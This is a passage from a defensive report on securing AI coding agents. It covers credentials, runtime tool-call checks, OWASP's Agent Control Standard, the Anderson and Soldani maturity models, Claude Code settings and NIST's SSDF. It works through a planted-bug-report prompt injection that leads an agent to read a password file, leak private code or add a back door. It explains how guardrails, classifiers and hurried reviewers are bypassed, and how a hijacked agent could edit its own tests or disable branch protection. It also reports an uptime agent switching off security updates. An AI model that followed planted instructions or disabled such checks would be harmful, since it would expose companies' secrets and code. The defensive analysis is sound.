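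The narrow credential may also be misleading if the agent runs on the developer's own computer. NIST describes agents that run under a user's local account and have the same access as the user. Such an agent could find credentials for other systems in the developer's files, however narrow its repository token is. NIST suggests using a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to limit what the agent can access.

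### Whether agent security is mainly identity security

Okta claims that "agentic AI readiness is identity readiness". Borah argues more specifically that five of OWASP's ten agent risks depend mainly on what a credential can do when the agent goes wrong. He includes goal hijacking because what a hijacked agent's identity can access limits the damage it can do.

The example supports much of this. Replacing the developer's token with a narrow one cuts the agent's access from many repositories to one, even if nobody detects the injection. The planted text can't change those permissions, however persuasive it is. This is a good reason to agree with NIST's position, quoted by Biometric Update, that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but it doesn't show that identity controls are sufficient.

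The joint guidance gives a useful test case, in which an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The agent has permission for both actions, but better identity controls could prevent the deletion, because the insider isn't in the privileged IT group and an update agent doesn't need to delete firewall logs.

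The identity argument is harder to apply to another of the agencies' examples, in which an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. No attacker is involved, the agent borrows no one's authority, and it may well need control over updates to manage servers. The bug-fixing agent has a similar weakness. A planted bug report could lead it to add a back door while fixing the bug, and narrowing its credentials would not prevent this because it needs permission to change the code.

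A commenter on NIST's post made the same objection, writing that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. NIST partly concedes this, warning that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials to gain more access.

Identity controls are therefore a good place to start when an agent can reach much more than it needs, as the bug-fixing agent can. They work when a harmful action differs from a normal one in who asked for it or what it touches. Otherwise, the company has to examine the action itself. ASD's ACSC recommends human approval for high-impact actions, monitoring for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, and ways to reverse mistakes. A company at Borah's stage 5 could still release the back door if its reviewers approved the agent's changes without reading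 them.

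## Tool permissions and runtime guardrails in a draft governance model

A narrow credential limits what the bug-fixing agent can reach, but the company also has to control what the agent does with that access. The Agentic Governance Maturity Model, a March 2026 draft on the Cloud Security Alliance's labs site, covers this in two of its seven dimensions: tool and capability management, and runtime behavioural controls.

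Companies rate themselves with 22 questions, about three per dimension on average, so a rating for runtime controls may depend on only a few answers. The draft has less standing than the CSA AISMM, which the Alliance released two months later. It is also separate from Acharya's AAGMM, which has a similar name.

A company usually decides on tool permissions before an agent starts work. Runtime guardrails then check each action as the agent attempts it. Other models treat this enforcement as fairly advanced. At governance level 3, OWASP requires software to enforce policies, and at a score of 4, SANS expects guardrails on agents' API calls. A company with written rules about tools but no software to apply them would fall short of both.

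### What a tool permission can limit

The simplest tool permission is a list of the tools an agent may call. A more precise one also limits the inputs, the data and the destination, or requires someone's approval. For the bug-fixing agent, each addition prevents something that the previous rules allowed:

| What the rule limits | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent may read files but not delete them | It reads the file that holds the database password |
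| Inputs | It may read only the folders that the bug concerns | It copies private code from those folders into a public description |
| Data and destination | Text from private files may not go to a public page | It adds a back door to the code it is fixing |
| Approval | A developer must approve each change | She approves the change without reading it |

Companies that follow only general AI standards may never get past the first row. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the management standard ISO 42001 call for risk committees and documentation, but not for technical controls such as validating the inputs to a tool call, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. The article is about a briefing from the consortium behind AIUC-1, a more technical standard, and the consortium benefits from pointing out this gap.

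Precise rules also require the company to know what its agents do. In the same briefing, only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The rest would have to guess at some of the tools and inputs their agents need, and would probably allow more than necessary to avoid interrupting work.

### The path of a checked tool call

Suppose the planted bug report has worked, and the agent's language model now tries to open the password file. With a runtime guardrail in place, the attempt goes through five steps:

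1. The model produces a request that names the file-reading tool and gives the path of the password file. Nothing has happened to the file yet, because only the host, the software that runs the agent, can carry out the request.
2. The host pauses and sends the request to a separate checker. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, calls this kind of interruption a hook. The checker receives the tool, its inputs, the agent's identity and the earlier turns of the session.
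3. The checker compares the request with the company's policy. It tests whether the agent may use this tool, whether the path is in a permitted folder, whether the data is sensitive and where the data would go.
4. The checker returns a verdict, which is to allow the call, block it or ask a person.
5. The host carries out the verdict and logs the request, the verdict and the rule that decided it.

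Here the path is outside the permitted folders, so the host blocks the call and the file stays closed. The model learns that the call failed and may try another route, so a series of blocked calls is a useful warning that someone has hijacked the agent. Other requests from the same agent would get different verdicts:

| Proposed call | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source file that contains the bug | Permitted tool and folder, no secrets | Allow |
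| Install a package missing from the approved list | Unknown supplier | Block |
| Post a description after reading private code and a stranger's bug report | Permitted tool, but private data could reach outsiders | Ask a person |

Developers can already build such checks. The *Hooks* documentation for Docker, a widely used tool for packaging and running software, describes commands that validate a tool's inputs, block dangerous operations and write every call to an audit file. Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* describes how that development toolkit can pause an agent before a tool call until a person approves or denies the call.

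A rule that permits any path beginning with the source folder would also permit one that begins there and then uses ".." to reach the password file, so the checker has to work out the real location first. The company also needs to decide what the host does when the checker crashes. If the host allows calls it can't check, an attacker can get past the guardrail by overloading the checker. If the host blocks them, the password stays safe, but a fault in the checker stops all work.

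The order of checks can matter too. In Dapr, hooks run in the order developers register them, and the first decision other than "proceed" prevents the remaining hooks from running. Suppose one hook removes passwords from outgoing text and a later one blocks posts to public pages. If the first hook finds a password and changes the text, the second never runs, and the agent can post the rest of the text publicly. Testing each hook separately would miss this problem because both would pass.

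### Why prompts and text filters aren't enough

Many companies start by telling the agent what not to do. For example, they might add "never open files that contain passwords" to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. But an attacker can override such instructions with a planted bug report, and an agent may fail to follow them even without an attack, as Replit's coding assistant did.

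Text filters examine the model's input and output. A filter might detect the planted instruction, or the database password in a description. But it has to recognise harmful text in any form, and an attacker can ask the agent to write the password backwards or spread it over several lines. A check that blocks the agent from opening the file doesn't depend on how anyone words the request or disguises the result.

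Resilient Cyber argues that every agent eventually has to act on an external system, and that a company can reliably enforce fixed rules at that point because it is outside the model's reasoning. The rules still have to be right. If the company puts the password file in a permitted folder by mistake, the checker will let the agent open it every time.

This reliability also depends on how the call is checked. Comparing a path with a list gives the same answer however persuasive the bug report is. Some companies instead use a second language model to judge whether a call is appropriate. That model can assess requests that no fixed rule covers, but if it reads the planted bug report in the session's history, the attacker may fool it too.

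Microsoft points out that ordinary policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar, return consistent permission decisions but don't represent an agent's loop. A company that uses one must still decide when to call it, what session information to collect and how to make the host enforce its decisions.

### Permitted calls that cause harm together

The bug-fixing agent has to read bug reports, read private code and post descriptions, so a sensible company permits all three. An attacker can exploit this by planting a bug report that leads the agent to read the private code it mentions and then post that code publicly. A checker that considers each call separately won't detect the attack, because each call is permitted.

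Reviewing every combination of tool calls in advance isn't realistic. An agent with 20 tools needs only 20 entries on a permission list, but it can call those tools in 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three. The inputs to each call can also vary, so the real total is far higher.

A checker can instead track which parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" a session has. When the agent opens the bug report, the checker marks the session as exposed to untrusted content. When the agent opens private code, the checker adds a second mark. A request to post publicly would complete the trifecta, so the checker blocks it or asks a person, although it would have allowed the same request at the start of the session.

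Such a rule requires someone to label the data. The company could treat every file as private and all outside text as untrusted unless it decides otherwise. This default is safer than the reverse, but it makes the rule apply more often. The bug-fixing agent would trigger the rule on almost every task, and a developer would have to approve nearly every description.

The company could avoid many of these approvals by applying least agency and redesigning the task. The agent could post its descriptions to an internal page, or a developer could read the report and give the agent only the name of the faulty function. Asking another language model to summarise the report would be less safe, because the summary could repeat the planted instruction.

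Splitting the work between agents can defeat the rule. For example, one agent reads the bug report and the private code, then passes a summary to another that can post publicly. Neither agent has all three properties when assessed separately, but together they can still leak private code. The company can catch this only if the marks travel with the data from one agent to the next. Fogel similarly says that existing controls tend to stay inside one vendor's product while the agent moves between a code editor, an MCP server and a build system.

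The trifecta also covers only data leaks. An agent can follow a planted instruction to delete a repository or add a back door without sending private data anywhere, so the company needs separate rules for destructive calls and a proper review of code changes.

### Two MCP incidents that a tool-call check would have missed

In September 2025, the email company Postmark warned customers about postmark-mcp, a package on the npm software registry that used its name without permission. The package let agents send email through Postmark, and its first 15 versions were harmless. The next version secretly copied outgoing messages to an address the attacker controlled.

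A checker between the agent and this server would have found nothing suspicious, because the agent's call specified an ordinary email to the right person and the package added the hidden recipient afterward. Allowing the server to connect only to Postmark wouldn't have helped much either, because the copies went out through Postmark along with the real messages.

The company needed controls on the package itself. At level 2 of OWASP's governance model, it would have an AI-BOM, which could show which agents used the package once the warning came out. To prevent the theft, the company would have had to pin the version its agents used and review each update before installing it. Automatic enforcement at level 3 could help by blocking unapproved versions. Even then, a reviewer who trusted the package because of its first 15 versions might have approved the next one.

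The other incident involved mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to MCP servers on other computers. In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. If a user connected to a malicious server, the server could send a specially written web address during login that made mcp-remote run commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

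This attack happened while the connection was being set up, before the agent called any tool, so again a check on tool calls would have come too late. Level 2 controls would have helped the company find and update the vulnerable copies if its AI-BOM included connecting software as well as servers. At level 3, software could have refused connections to servers that weren't on an approved list. This would have kept out an unknown server but not an approved one that an attacker had taken over. A sandbox around mcp-remote would have limited the damage in both cases.

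A token with narrow permissions would have given little protection against this flaw, because the attacker's commands ran with the user's access to the computer. A company could therefore do well on both agent identity and tool permissions and still be exposed through the software that connects agents to tools.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Maturity models call for runtime enforcement without specifying how to build it. OWASP's governance level 3, for example, doesn't set out which actions to check, what information the checker needs or which verdicts it can return. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to define all three so that the same controls can work with different agents.

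The project released version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026. Its coordinators work for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation and said it would extend OWASP's guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement".

The standard has three parts, called Instrument, Trace and Inspect. Instrument defines the hooks at which a host must request a decision. Trace defines how to record each decision in formats that security teams' monitoring tools already accept. Inspect defines a list of the agent's models, tools and MCP servers, and the list updates as they change. It could show that postmark-mcp had changed version, but not that the new version was malicious.

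Version 0.1.0 of ACS has 16 hooks. They cover the start and end of a session, messages from the user, tool calls and their results, the agent's memory, the documents it retrieves and any agents it starts. The hook on tool results matters for the bug-fixing agent because the planted text arrives as the result of a permitted call to the MCP server. The checker can then mark the session as exposed to untrusted content before the model acts on the text.

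The checker, which the standard calls a Guardian Agent, can return five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. The host may also record the agent's intent at the start, though the standard doesn't require it. Nothing may change that record later, so if the recorded intent is to fix a bug in the payment form, a planted report can't rewrite it, and the checker can compare each later call with the original task. Someone still has to decide whether opening a particular file is part of that task.

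ACS protects the session's history with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. In a chain, each hash depends on the one before it:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash + new event)

If someone removes the event in which the agent opened the password file, every hash after it will be wrong. But an attacker who controls the whole record could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent's host can't change it.

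The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* explains that a common standard would make a company's rules portable across agent frameworks. That could save work, and the standard could also make maturity ratings easier to verify. To test a claim that the company enforces its policies, an assessor could have the bug-fixing agent request a dummy password file and check that the host blocks and logs the call.

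However, ACS standardises how a host requests a decision, not what the decision should be. A company could implement all 16 hooks with a checker that allows every call. It would conform to the interface without being any safer, so an assessor also has to examine the policy behind the hooks.

The standard is also at an early stage. According to a copy of the Agent Control Standard project's plans, version 0.1 is a public preview, and a sample Guardian Agent is planned for version 1. Extending MCP to support deny and modify operations would come only in version 3 of the standard. Until then, a company has to rely on the agent's host to enforce those verdicts. The Agent Control Standard launch statement says separate groups were still working on agent identity and on coding agents, including hooks for file edits and commands.

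ACS also has competitors, which weakens the case for portability. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which shares the initials, also separates the component that makes a decision from the host that enforces it. The Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation acquired a third specification, Autonomous Action Runtime Management, according to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026). The two organisations behind the best-known maturity models for agents have therefore adopted different specifications for runtime control. A company that uses products based on both may have to write its rules twice.

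### How often guardrails and reviewers make mistakes

Guardrails that look for malicious text perform much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The models involved are now old, but a low error rate on a fixed set of known attacks is still poor evidence of how a guardrail will do against someone who can keep trying.

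Help Net Security also reports that Stanford researchers bypassed the safety training of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57% by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on new examples. A stranger who files a bug report can't do that, so the figures aren't error rates for runtime guardrails. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab and co-founded an AI security company, uses the figures to argue that companies need controls on actions as well as on models.

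In March 2026, Anthropic described an automatic mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a guardrail classifier decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic sells the product, but the results aren't especially favorable to it.

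Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can produce a lot of work. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and one of them is harmful. A guardrail with Anthropic's error rates would have an 83% chance of catching the harmful call, but it would also stop about 40 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. A developer who reviews every alarm will soon learn that approving the call is nearly always correct.

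Many people seem to have learned this already. Before the automatic mode, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those approvals were mistakes. But Anthropic built the classifier to reduce the number of requests because it was concerned that users were approving them without reading.

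Companies can make human approval more reliable by asking for it less often. For example, a fixed rule can block access to the password file without involving anyone. For the remaining requests, the reviewer should see the exact text the agent will post and where that text came from. The agent's summary isn't enough, because a hijacked agent can describe a harmful change as a routine fix.

Companies can also measure their own error rates. Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, told Help Net Security that a set of test attacks should run automatically whenever a company changes an agent's model, prompt or configuration. A company could test its reviewers in a similar way, by occasionally mixing a harmless request that breaks its policy in with the real ones and counting how often someone approves it. If reviewers approve four out of ten such requests, the company shouldn't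 rely on human approval to stop the planted bug report.

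## Maturity levels for the use of coding agents

Human approval matters most with coding agents, because the reviewer is often the last person who could stop a harmful change before customers run it. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 projects in OWASP's data, the largest group, and Help Net Security reports that they include the five fastest-growing projects. Claude Code had 22 published security advisories, second only to the workflow platform n8n, which had 57. This doesn't mean Claude Code is less secure than projects with fewer advisories, since popular tools attract more people looking for flaws.

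Two maturity models deal specifically with coding agents, which the CSA AISMM covers in a single category, DEV. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) rates how well a codebase guides and checks the agents that work on it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) rates how firmly an organisation controls its agents.

### Anderson's six levels

In December 2025, Anderson, who works at IBM Research, began building KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers, with Claude Code and no human team. After two weeks of fast progress, builds kept breaking and the agent changed files he hadn't asked it to touch. He was spending more time reviewing and undoing its work than he would have spent writing the code. His levels describe how he recovered by adding one kind of feedback after another.

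| Level | What the codebase has | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Nothing that carries over from one session to the next | Start every task and check all the output |
| 2. Instructed | Files of written rules that the agent reads at the start of each session | Write the rules |
| 3. Measured | Tests, and records of how often people accept the agent's changes | Interpret the results |
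| 4. Adaptive | Software that acts on those results automatically | Oversee the process |
| 5. Semi-automated | Agents that find problems and propose fixes unprompted | Approve each change |
| 6. Fully autonomous | Several coordinated agents that merge their own changes and undo failures | Set policy and audit afterwards |

Anderson considers testing his most important investment. One of his tests, for drag-and-drop, passed only 85% of the time because of a timing fault, which he spent three days fixing. A developer can rerun such a test, but when test results determine which changes are accepted, an unreliable test blocks good changes at random.

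At level 4, his software recorded how many of the agents' changes he accepted in each category of work. In one category he had accepted 11 and rejected 129, so the software stopped assigning that work.

Level 6 has eight criteria, including automatic merging, a dashboard, human review for high-risk parts of the code and a documented way to reverse an agent's changes. Anderson says he defines levels by feedback, not by how much autonomy the agents have. The step from level 5 to level 6 doesn't fit that definition well, because it largely consists of people no longer approving each change.

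The evidence comes from one maintainer's four months on one project, and Anderson acknowledges that nobody has validated the model elsewhere. Some of his conclusions also go further than his data. The project merged 16 changes a day in January and 81 a day in April, and he credits the April surge to Hive, his system for coordinating several agents. But Hive had been running for only about a week and had merged just over 20 changes by itself, about 1% of the project's roughly 2,100 that month.

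He also reports that Hive's changes caused no incidents in production, and concludes that this validates the tests and other safeguards from the lower levels. Twenty changes are too few to show that. Even if one in ten such changes caused an incident on average, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none in 20.

### Soldani's five levels

Soldani wrote his handbook independently of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. The first edition came out in August 2026 and a revised one in November. He drafted and checked it with the help of AI coding agents, and no other person reviewed it. The maturity model is in an appendix, and he offers it "as a sequencing aid, not as a standard". He hasn't tested it on a set of organisations.

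| Level | Controls | Evidence | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Unmanaged | None, because developers install and configure agents by themselves | None | Nobody |
| 1. Visible | None, but the company knows who uses what | A list of users and plans, and a sample of the settings on their machines | Engineering manager |
| 2. Bounded | Central settings that block access to credential files, disable the mode without approvals and restrict connectors and plugins, plus a sandbox where possible | Sampled machines have the intended settings, and a tester has seen a rule block something | Security engineering |
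| 3. Evidenced | Level 2, plus activity logs that someone reviews, and a gate for anything an agent publishes, merges or sends | Staff can trace every action to a single prompt, and a named reviewer is independent of the author | Head of engineering, with security assurance |
| 4. Governed | Level 3, plus named approval for autonomous work, pinned versions of add-ons and rules on where data is kept | A register of autonomous workloads and their owners, and an incident procedure that staff have practised | Executive risk owner |

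Soldani also describes how companies fool themselves at each step. Before level 2, they write their standards into the agent's instruction file and treat those instructions as controls. Before level 3, they collect logs that nobody reads, or appoint a second agent as an independent reviewer even though it starts with a copy of the first agent's conversation. If that conversation includes a bug report planted by an attacker, the reviewer also reads the attacker's instructions.

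He doesn't think every organisation needs level 4. He thinks two researchers who work at level 2 and check their releases carefully are better off than a big company at level 3 that hasn't tested its blocking rules. By his own definitions, however, that company isn't at level 3, because level 3 includes level 2, which requires a tested rule. He evidently expects some companies to claim a level without evidence.

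Autonomy comes last in both models. Before allowing it, Anderson requires reliable tests and measurements, while Soldani requires a named person to accept the remaining risk.

### Controls an agent can change

Anderson's levels rely largely on files in the repository, such as instructions, tests and thresholds. At level 5, his system updates its own guidance every week. For example, it learned from past decisions that he was most likely to accept changes under 50 lines.

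This can improve the code, but it is a weak defence against an attacker. A hijacked agent that can edit the instruction file or the tests can delete the rule it is about to break or the test that would fail. A company that relies on these files for security should require a person to approve any change to them.

The same applies to the files that configure the build system, because build systems often hold valuable credentials. In March 2026, attackers used another company's compromised build tool to obtain the token for publishing LiteLLM, a software package that many agent frameworks use. They published two versions with a back door. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours before the malicious code was removed.

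Soldani distinguishes written instructions, which are only advice, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces. But an enforced control may still be within the agent's reach:

| Control | What enforces it | What could let the agent change it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing | Write access to the instruction file |
| Tests and build checks | The build system | Permission to edit the tests or build files |
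| Permission rules in the project | The agent's software | Write access to the project's settings file |
| Centrally managed settings | The agent's software | Administrator rights on the developer's computer |
| Sandbox and network limits | The operating system | Local settings, if the company leaves the sandbox optional |
| Protected branch and required review | The service that hosts the repository | A token with administrator rights over the repository |

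The developer's borrowed token could therefore undermine the branch protection in the last row. A protected branch is a copy of the code that the hosting service updates only when a change meets certain conditions, such as passing the tests and getting another person's approval. If the token carries the developer's administrator rights to the repository, a hijacked bug-fixing agent could use it to turn the protection off.

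### Central settings and permission modes

Companies can control Claude Code through settings deployed to every developer's machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives an example configuration that blocks the agent from reading a file and a folder of secrets, disables the mode that skips approval prompts, and ignores any permission rules that developers add themselves. With few exceptions, a developer's own settings can only make the company's restrictions stricter.

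These settings can fail without anyone noticing. A company may deliver them from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. If the security team installs a strict file on every machine and another team later sets one unrelated option in the online console, most of the strict file stops applying because the console ranks higher. Developers see no warning, but an administrator can find the problem with a status command, which is why Soldani's level 2 calls for samples from real machines.

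The settings also apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by using a different agent. Sessions on Anthropic's cloud servers don't read the settings file on the developer's machine.

Permission modes determine which actions need approval. Anthropic warns that the "bypassPermissions" mode skips approval prompts even when the agent writes to the folder that contains its own settings. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, teams can share permission rules by storing them in a file in the repository. An agent in bypass mode could delete a blocking rule from that file, but it couldn't delete one from the central settings without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers or virtual machines, and lets administrators disable it.

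### Sandboxes, secrets and connectors

A rule against reading the password file doesn't fully protect it. Soldani points out that such rules cover the agent's file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. The bug-fixing agent writes and runs tests, and any of those tests could read the file. A sandbox prevents this because the operating system blocks access to the file, whichever program tries to open it.

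Network limits restrict where the agent can send data. A company can list the permitted domains and prevent developers from adding to the list. This would stop the agent from sending the password to an attacker's website. But the agent needs access to the service that hosts the repository, so it could still post the password in the description of a change.

Connectors need their own list of approved servers. A company can list the MCP servers that Claude Code may use, and if a mistake makes the list unreadable, Claude Code blocks all MCP servers until someone fixes it. Other settings stop being enforced when they contain a mistake. For example, if the company mistypes the minimum version that developers must run, Claude Code drops the requirement. Lists of approved commands are not a complete defence either, because the Cursor flaw CVE-2026-22708 let attackers misuse approved commands.

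Soldani's own mistakes are a good reason to test these controls. His first edition included a file meant to keep secrets out of a repository, but he had put a comment on the same line as each pattern, so Git matched none of them. Anyone who copied the file could have committed their passwords. A reader who tried to commit a dummy secret would have found the error in a minute. His example of a company policy also contained a value that Claude Code doesn't accept.

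Test results also go out of date. Seven of the projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily, and Soldani counted 63 documented changes in behaviour across about 160 releases of Claude Code. He recommends retesting important rules every quarter.

### Records of what an agent wrote

Claude Code can add a line to each commit, or saved change, to show that an agent helped write it. A company can't rely on this line to find every commit that contains an agent's code, because any level of settings, including the developer's own, can turn it off.

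Even perfect labels would cover only work that ends up in the repository. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that failed repairs and abandoned tasks leave no commit, and argues that companies need records from the agent's run. If the bug-fixing agent opened the password file, sent the contents elsewhere and changed no code, the repository's history would not record it.

Soldani's level 3 deals with this by requiring logs that link every action to the prompt that caused it, so the logs would show that the agent opened the file.

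### Review when agents write most of the code

Code review is a long-established control, and NIST's SSDF includes it. The best evidence of how well it works when agents write most of the code comes from a study of one company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

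By April 2026, active developers were each writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone, they estimated an increase of 1.46 times. Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
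|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their original number, so the percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a human comment also grew, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were doing more work, but agents were producing code faster than the company could add reviewers.

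Quality didn't visibly collapse. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that AI reviewers missed, at least one of these measures would probably have worsened.

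These results don't show that a company can safely skip human review. A stable merge rate means little once the company has made changes easier to approve. People reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and He and colleagues note that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also didn't examine attacks. If a planted bug report led an agent to add a back door, the software would keep working normally, and nobody would have a reason to reverse the change.

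In two studies, the volume of changes is a more likely explanation for the fall in human review than a particular trust in AI-written code. He and colleagues found that a developer's AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other work that month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, at under 30%.

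Anderson's project has the same problem in an extreme form. At level 5, people approve every change. If one maintainer had approved all 81 changes a day in April, he would have had about six minutes for each, even if he did nothing else in an eight-hour day. This process would get full credit under a maturity model whose only criterion is whether a company requires approval.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. For the bug-fixing agent, a company might let automated checks approve spelling corrections but require a person to read any change to login code, tests or build files. Reviewers would then have more time for the changes where a back door would do the most damage.

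### Rating the bug-fixing agent on both models

In an example of level 5 on Anderson's scale, the bug-fixing agent works on a codebase with clear instruction files and reliable tests that cover 90% of the code. Software tracks which kinds of fix people accept, stops assigning the kinds they usually reject and updates the agent's guidance. The agent picks up new bug reports unprompted, and a developer approves each change.

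The agent also runs on the developer's long-lived token, with her default settings, and she hasn't told anyone. If the company manages its other coding agents no better, it is at level 0 on Soldani's scale.

If a stranger files the planted bug report and the agent copies the database password into the description of a change, every test still passes because the code is fine. The feedback loops behind the level 5 rating check the quality of the agent's code, but not which files it opens or where it sends their contents.

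Moving up Anderson's scale could increase the danger. The company could meet all eight criteria for level 6 without changing the agent's token or putting the agent in a sandbox, because none of the criteria covers credentials or network access. If a planted report then led the agent to add a back door that passed the tests, the change would enter the codebase without human review unless it touched code the company had marked as high-risk.

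To reach Soldani's level 1, the company would need to find the agent and the others like it. At level 2 it would deploy central settings and a sandbox, and confirm with a dummy file that the agent can't read passwords. The planted report would then not expose the real password, as long as the agent ran in Claude Code or another product the company controlled equally well. The codebase would stay at level 5 on Anderson's scale, since none of this affects its tests or instructions.

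Conversely, a company at Soldani's level 3 could be at level 1 on Anderson's scale if its codebase had few tests and no written instructions. Its agents couldn't reach the password, but they would keep making the same mistakes, and reviewers would have to find those mistakes by reading the code.

A company should therefore rate the codebase and the agent's access separately, and use the lower rating to set how much the agent may do alone. It also needs to check the agent's identity, because none of Soldani's five levels explicitly requires an agent to have its own identity. At level 2, the bug-fixing agent could still be using the developer's token.

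## Where the models overlap and conflict with NIST's secure software framework

Until January 2026, companies that sold software to the US government had to attest that they followed parts of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Many of them probably had secure development practices before they adopted coding agents, so they need to know how much of a maturity model for agents those practices already cover.

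SSDF covers the bug-fixing agent's code well, but it covers little of what the agent does while it works. Most apparent conflicts with the maturity models are differences in scope, and a company can follow both. The clearest exception is rules written for people, such as requiring a second factor at login, which an unattended agent can't provide.

### Four groups of practices

A company can add SSDF's practices to whatever development process it already uses. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, sort 21 practices into four groups:

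| Group | Aim | Examples of practices |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | People, processes and technology are ready for secure development | Roles (PO.2), tools (PO.3), development environments (PO.5) |
| Protect the Software (PS) | Nobody can tamper with the software or reach it without permission | Access to code (PS.1), archives and provenance (PS.3) |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Releases have as few vulnerabilities as possible | Outside components (PW.4), code review (PW.7), testing (PW.8) |
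| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | The company finds and fixes the vulnerabilities that remain, and prevents similar ones | Finding them (RV.1), fixing them (RV.2), root causes (RV.3) |

The practices contain 49 tasks, most of which come with examples and references to other standards. PS.1, for instance, has a single task, which is to store code so that only authorised people, tools and services have access to it. The examples include linking every change to an individual account and having the code's owner approve changes that other people make.

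The examples are optional, and a company can carry out all 49 tasks in other ways. This matters when comparing the framework with agent maturity models, because much of what would help with agents is in the examples.

SSDF has no maturity levels. NIST doesn't rank the practices, and their order doesn't indicate which to adopt first. A company chooses among them according to risk, cost, feasibility and whether they apply to its work. For example, a team that doesn't use a compiler can ignore the advice on configuring one. SSDF says that some practices are foundational and that more advanced ones depend on them, but it doesn't identify the foundational ones.

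### The AI profile and the draft revision

In July 2024, NIST extended SSDF to AI with a "profile", a version of the framework adapted to one use. The profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), is for companies that build AI models, companies that build software on those models, and their customers.

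The profile has 48 tasks, six of them new. Five of the new ones protect training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which a company using someone else's model usually doesn't have. The sixth, PO.5.3, is more relevant to the bug-fixing agent. It calls for continuous monitoring of how software behaves in development environments, so that staff can notice suspicious activity such as an agent opening a password file.

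Several recommendations attached to older tasks would also help:

- Look continuously for passwords and keys stored as plain text in each development environment (PO.5.1).
- Log, analyse and validate a model's inputs and outputs, and clean or drop those with problems (PW.5.1).
- Check that a model isn't in a position to make significant security decisions without a person (PW.1.1).
- Decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version (RV.2.2).

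The profile is less useful for agents because it leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems and treats human-written and AI-generated code the same. Booth and colleagues don't distinguish between the two kinds of code because they assume that a company will check all code before using it. That is reasonable, but it depends on the checks keeping up with the volume of code, and human review didn't keep up at the company that He and colleagues studied.

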